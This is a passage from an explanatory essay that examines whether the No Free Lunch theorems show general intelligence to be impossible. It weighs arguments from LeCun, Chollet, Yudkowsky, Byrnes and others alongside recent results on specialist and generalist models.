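LeCun gave a more mathematical argument in an earlier AI Podcast interview, *Yann LeCun*, in which he called human intelligence "ridiculously specialized". There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ rules that give a yes-or-no answer to every combination of n yes-or-no inputs. Ten inputs allow about 10³⁰⁸ rules, and a brain could learn very few of them. But no physical machine could do much better. With 300 inputs, a typical rule takes about 10⁹⁰ bits to write down, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Almost all of these rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn.

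LeCun developed his position in a February 2026 paper with Goldfeder and two other co-authors. They argue that definitions of AGI should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They say definitions that cover every computable task are infeasible, citing the No Free Lunch theorem. They call definitions based on human abilities or paid work inconsistent, because these describe a limited range of tasks as general. In reply to Hassabis, they argue that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, limits on memory, time and attention leave people able to handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

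Hassabis's claim has another weakness. A machine that can run any program can't necessarily find the right program from data. By Putnam's argument, no single computable system can learn everything computable, even with unlimited time and memory. Hassabis's other claim, that general intelligence doesn't have to be universal, is better supported.

### The argument in premises

Chollet gave a particularly direct version of the argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which disputed that AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability. He wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that we know this from the No Free Lunch theorem, because no algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky quoted and answered this passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published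 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Averaged over all possible problems with equal weights, no algorithm does better than any other.
2. A general intelligence would have to do better than other algorithms on that average.
3. Therefore, there can be no general intelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is a theorem under the conditions set out earlier. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which few definitions of general intelligence imply. Goldfeder and colleagues list seven definitions, including matching a well-educated adult, doing almost any cognitive task that people can do, and outperforming people at most economically valuable work. None includes an equally weighted average over all problems. Legg and Hutter's definition comes closest because it covers every computable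 environment, but their measure weights those environments unequally.

If the second premise were true, nobody would be more intelligent than anything else, because a person, an octopus and a program that guesses at random all tie on the uniform average. Yet people can design aircraft, which neither of the others can do. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said it was "not a promising sign" to cite the theorem to claim anything useful about AI's limits.

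The argument is sound if its second premise is instead that a general intelligence must succeed at every problem that any other learner can solve. The argument then needs no average, because every learner fails on some problem that another learner solves. The neuroscientist Blake Richards made roughly this argument in a 2022 interview, saying that AGI is impossible if it means being "literally good at anything". He added that the proof covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody needs an AI to do, and that no such proof exists for the tasks people care about.

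In *Response to Blake Richards*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses "general" as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", which allows for exceptions, unlike a general proof in mathematics. In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, he imagines a single AI that does the work of every researcher in the world, each thinking a thousand times faster. Such a system would still tie with random guessing on the uniform average, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

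### How one learner can be more general than another

Chollet also argued that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He wrote that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus, and a human in being human. Yudkowsky replied that some problems are broader than others, and illustrated this with rules for predicting coin tosses.

One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, starts at 50% and learns from the tosses. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

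$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After four heads and no tails, for example, it gives heads a probability of 5/6. A third rule, which stands in for a person, does the same but also detects repeating patterns. The table compares their long-run average loss, in bits per toss, with that of a rule that always gives heads 50%. Lower is better.

| Sequence | Always 50% | Always 73% | Rule of succession | Pattern-finder |
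|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 73% of the time | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Heads 7% of the time | 1.00 | 1.79 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rule of succession eventually matches the 73% rule on the coin that suits it and does better on the other two coins. The pattern-finder matches the rule of succession on the three coins and does better on the repeating sequence. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be perverse not to call the later rules more general.

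This extra generality adds little loss. On any sequence of 1,000 tosses, the rule of succession loses at most about 4.7 bits more than always saying 50%. On 1,000 heads in a row, it loses about 10 bits, while always saying 50% loses 1,000. Its average loss over all possible sequences, weighted equally, is still slightly higher than that of always saying 50%, because nearly all sequences look like fair coin tosses.

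The ordering therefore assumes, as Yudkowsky openly says, that patterns are more common than equal weights would imply. Chollet was right that a learner needs a bias, and Majumdar is right that generality is relative to some distribution of tasks, but that distribution can be very broad. Yudkowsky points out that people can walk on the Moon, where no human ancestor ever lived, because induction from past experience still works there. People would fail in a universe where each measurement of an electron's charge was unrelated to the last.

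### Limited resources

Goldfeder and colleagues also present an argument about energy as another way to frame the theorem. A system that spends a finite amount of energy learning a finite set of tasks should outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because the energy for each task then approaches zero.

The energy argument is separate from the No Free Lunch theorems, which put no limit on energy or computing time and imply that specialists and generalists tie on average. Under the energy argument, specialists win at their own tasks, but this depends on the energy and computing time each task takes to learn. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* suggests that people often have this resource-limited version in mind when they cite the theorem, and notes that this version doesn't establish how much better the specialist would be. A generalist that is 1% worse at each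 of a thousand tasks might still be more useful.

The argument also assumes that an agent must spend separate effort on each task. But a child who learns long multiplication can multiply any pair of numbers without having to learn each pair separately. Tasks compete for resources only to the extent that they have nothing in common. Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that planning problems are intractable in the worst case, so an agent benefits from restricting itself to problems with exploitable structure. But a general agent that recognises the same structure can exploit it too.

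*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 blog post, separates the two arguments. It calls the theorems uninteresting here because nobody needs an intelligence that performs well in every environment, then asks whether generalists might still be far worse than specialists. In its example, an AI has social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three scores. If scores of (10, 10, 10) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to achieve, the specialist is two and a half times as powerful. If abilities also interfere with each other, combining (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) might give only (21, 21, 5), which is less powerful than either specialist.

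These numbers are invented, so the example shows only that specialists could have such an advantage. One commenter argued against this by pointing out that people learned chemical engineering and programming before evolution had produced any creature specialised in them.

Experiments show that specialist neural networks can outperform generalists of the same size. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) trained networks to predict what happens next in Atari video games. On four representative games, a network trained only on that game predicted it better than a network of the same size trained on 26 games. But making the 26-game network larger never hurt its performance, and the paper suggests that the variety of games kept it from fitting accidental details of any single game.

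*MoEMB* (2026) looked for the cause of a similar shortfall in models that represent images and text as lists of numbers. The researchers found that training on one task hardly ever pushed the model's parameters in a direction that harmed another, and they attributed most of the shortfall to the models' limited capacity. If so, more capacity can recover much of what the generalist loses, though a specialist with the same capacity might still do better.

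Skills can also transfer between tasks. *Vero* (2026) trained models on six categories of visual reasoning. Training on a single category often left performance on the others unchanged or made it worse, but training on spatial tasks raised one model's score on science and mathematics by 6.6 points. With the same amount of computing, training on a mixture improved both tested models in all six categories, by 0.3 to 5.2 points. These gains are relative to the models before training, so they show that a model can learn the six categories together without getting worse at any of them, but not that it beats models trained on a single category at that category.

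With enough capacity, a generalist can perform as well as specialists on their own tasks. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a model with no avoidable loss on an equal mixture of tasks matches every specialist on each of them. In this theory, avoidable loss comes from treating two situations as the same when some task requires different predictions for them. Any such mistake on one task would also raise the loss on the mixture, so a model with no avoidable loss on the mixture has none on any single task. The theorem doesn't establish how large the model has to be.

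### Proteins and laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry could match a specialist at either. They cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress on protein structures because its designers built and trained it for that task. They allow an exception for a system that specialises internally, for example by sending each task to a different part of the network.

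That exception is broad. Byrnes says that an AI as general as a competent person, if asked to fold proteins, would download AlphaFold, or try to invent it if it didn't exist. Protein folding and traffic control have little in common, but many of the same skills are useful for working out what kind of system would solve each problem and then building it. Richards suggested that a society of specialists might be good at everything without counting as an AGI. Byrnes would count an AI that can call on specialists, and build new ones as needed, as a typical AGI.

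The best general-purpose models of late 2026 already combine abilities that might have required separate systems, and being among the best in one field has not made them poor in the others. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 lead Artificial Analysis' index, although their strengths differ. GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics while staying close to Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

This is strong evidence that one system can perform well across many kinds of intellectual work that people care about. It is weaker evidence about how generalists compare with specialists, because these tests mostly compare generalists with each other. The tests also leave out physical chores such as laundry. The evidence doesn't affect the theorems' result about the uniform average.

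Researchers disagree about whether this breadth amounts to general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports their conclusion that language models were already AGI by reasonable standards in early 2026. But no model in Hong's test met Epoch AI's standard for employees. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against hasty conclusions from either kind of result, because a very capable system may fail at tasks that seem obvious to people, and excellent results on one type of task don't guarantee broad ability.

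Doubts about current methods are also separate from the theorems. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis, at Davos in January 2026, put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50% but thought it might take one or two more breakthroughs. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because it would have to reproduce complex systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. That argument does not depend on the No Free Lunch theorems, so it needs its own assessment.

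LeCun and his co-authors propose that researchers aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at any task people can do and to do useful tasks that people can't. This goal is at least as broad as most of the definitions of AGI they reject. Much of their dispute with Hassabis is therefore about whether "general" is the right word for such a system, which the theorems cannot settle. The practical disagreement is about whether to build one broad system or many specialists. That depends on how much different tasks have in common and on the drawbacks of learning them together.
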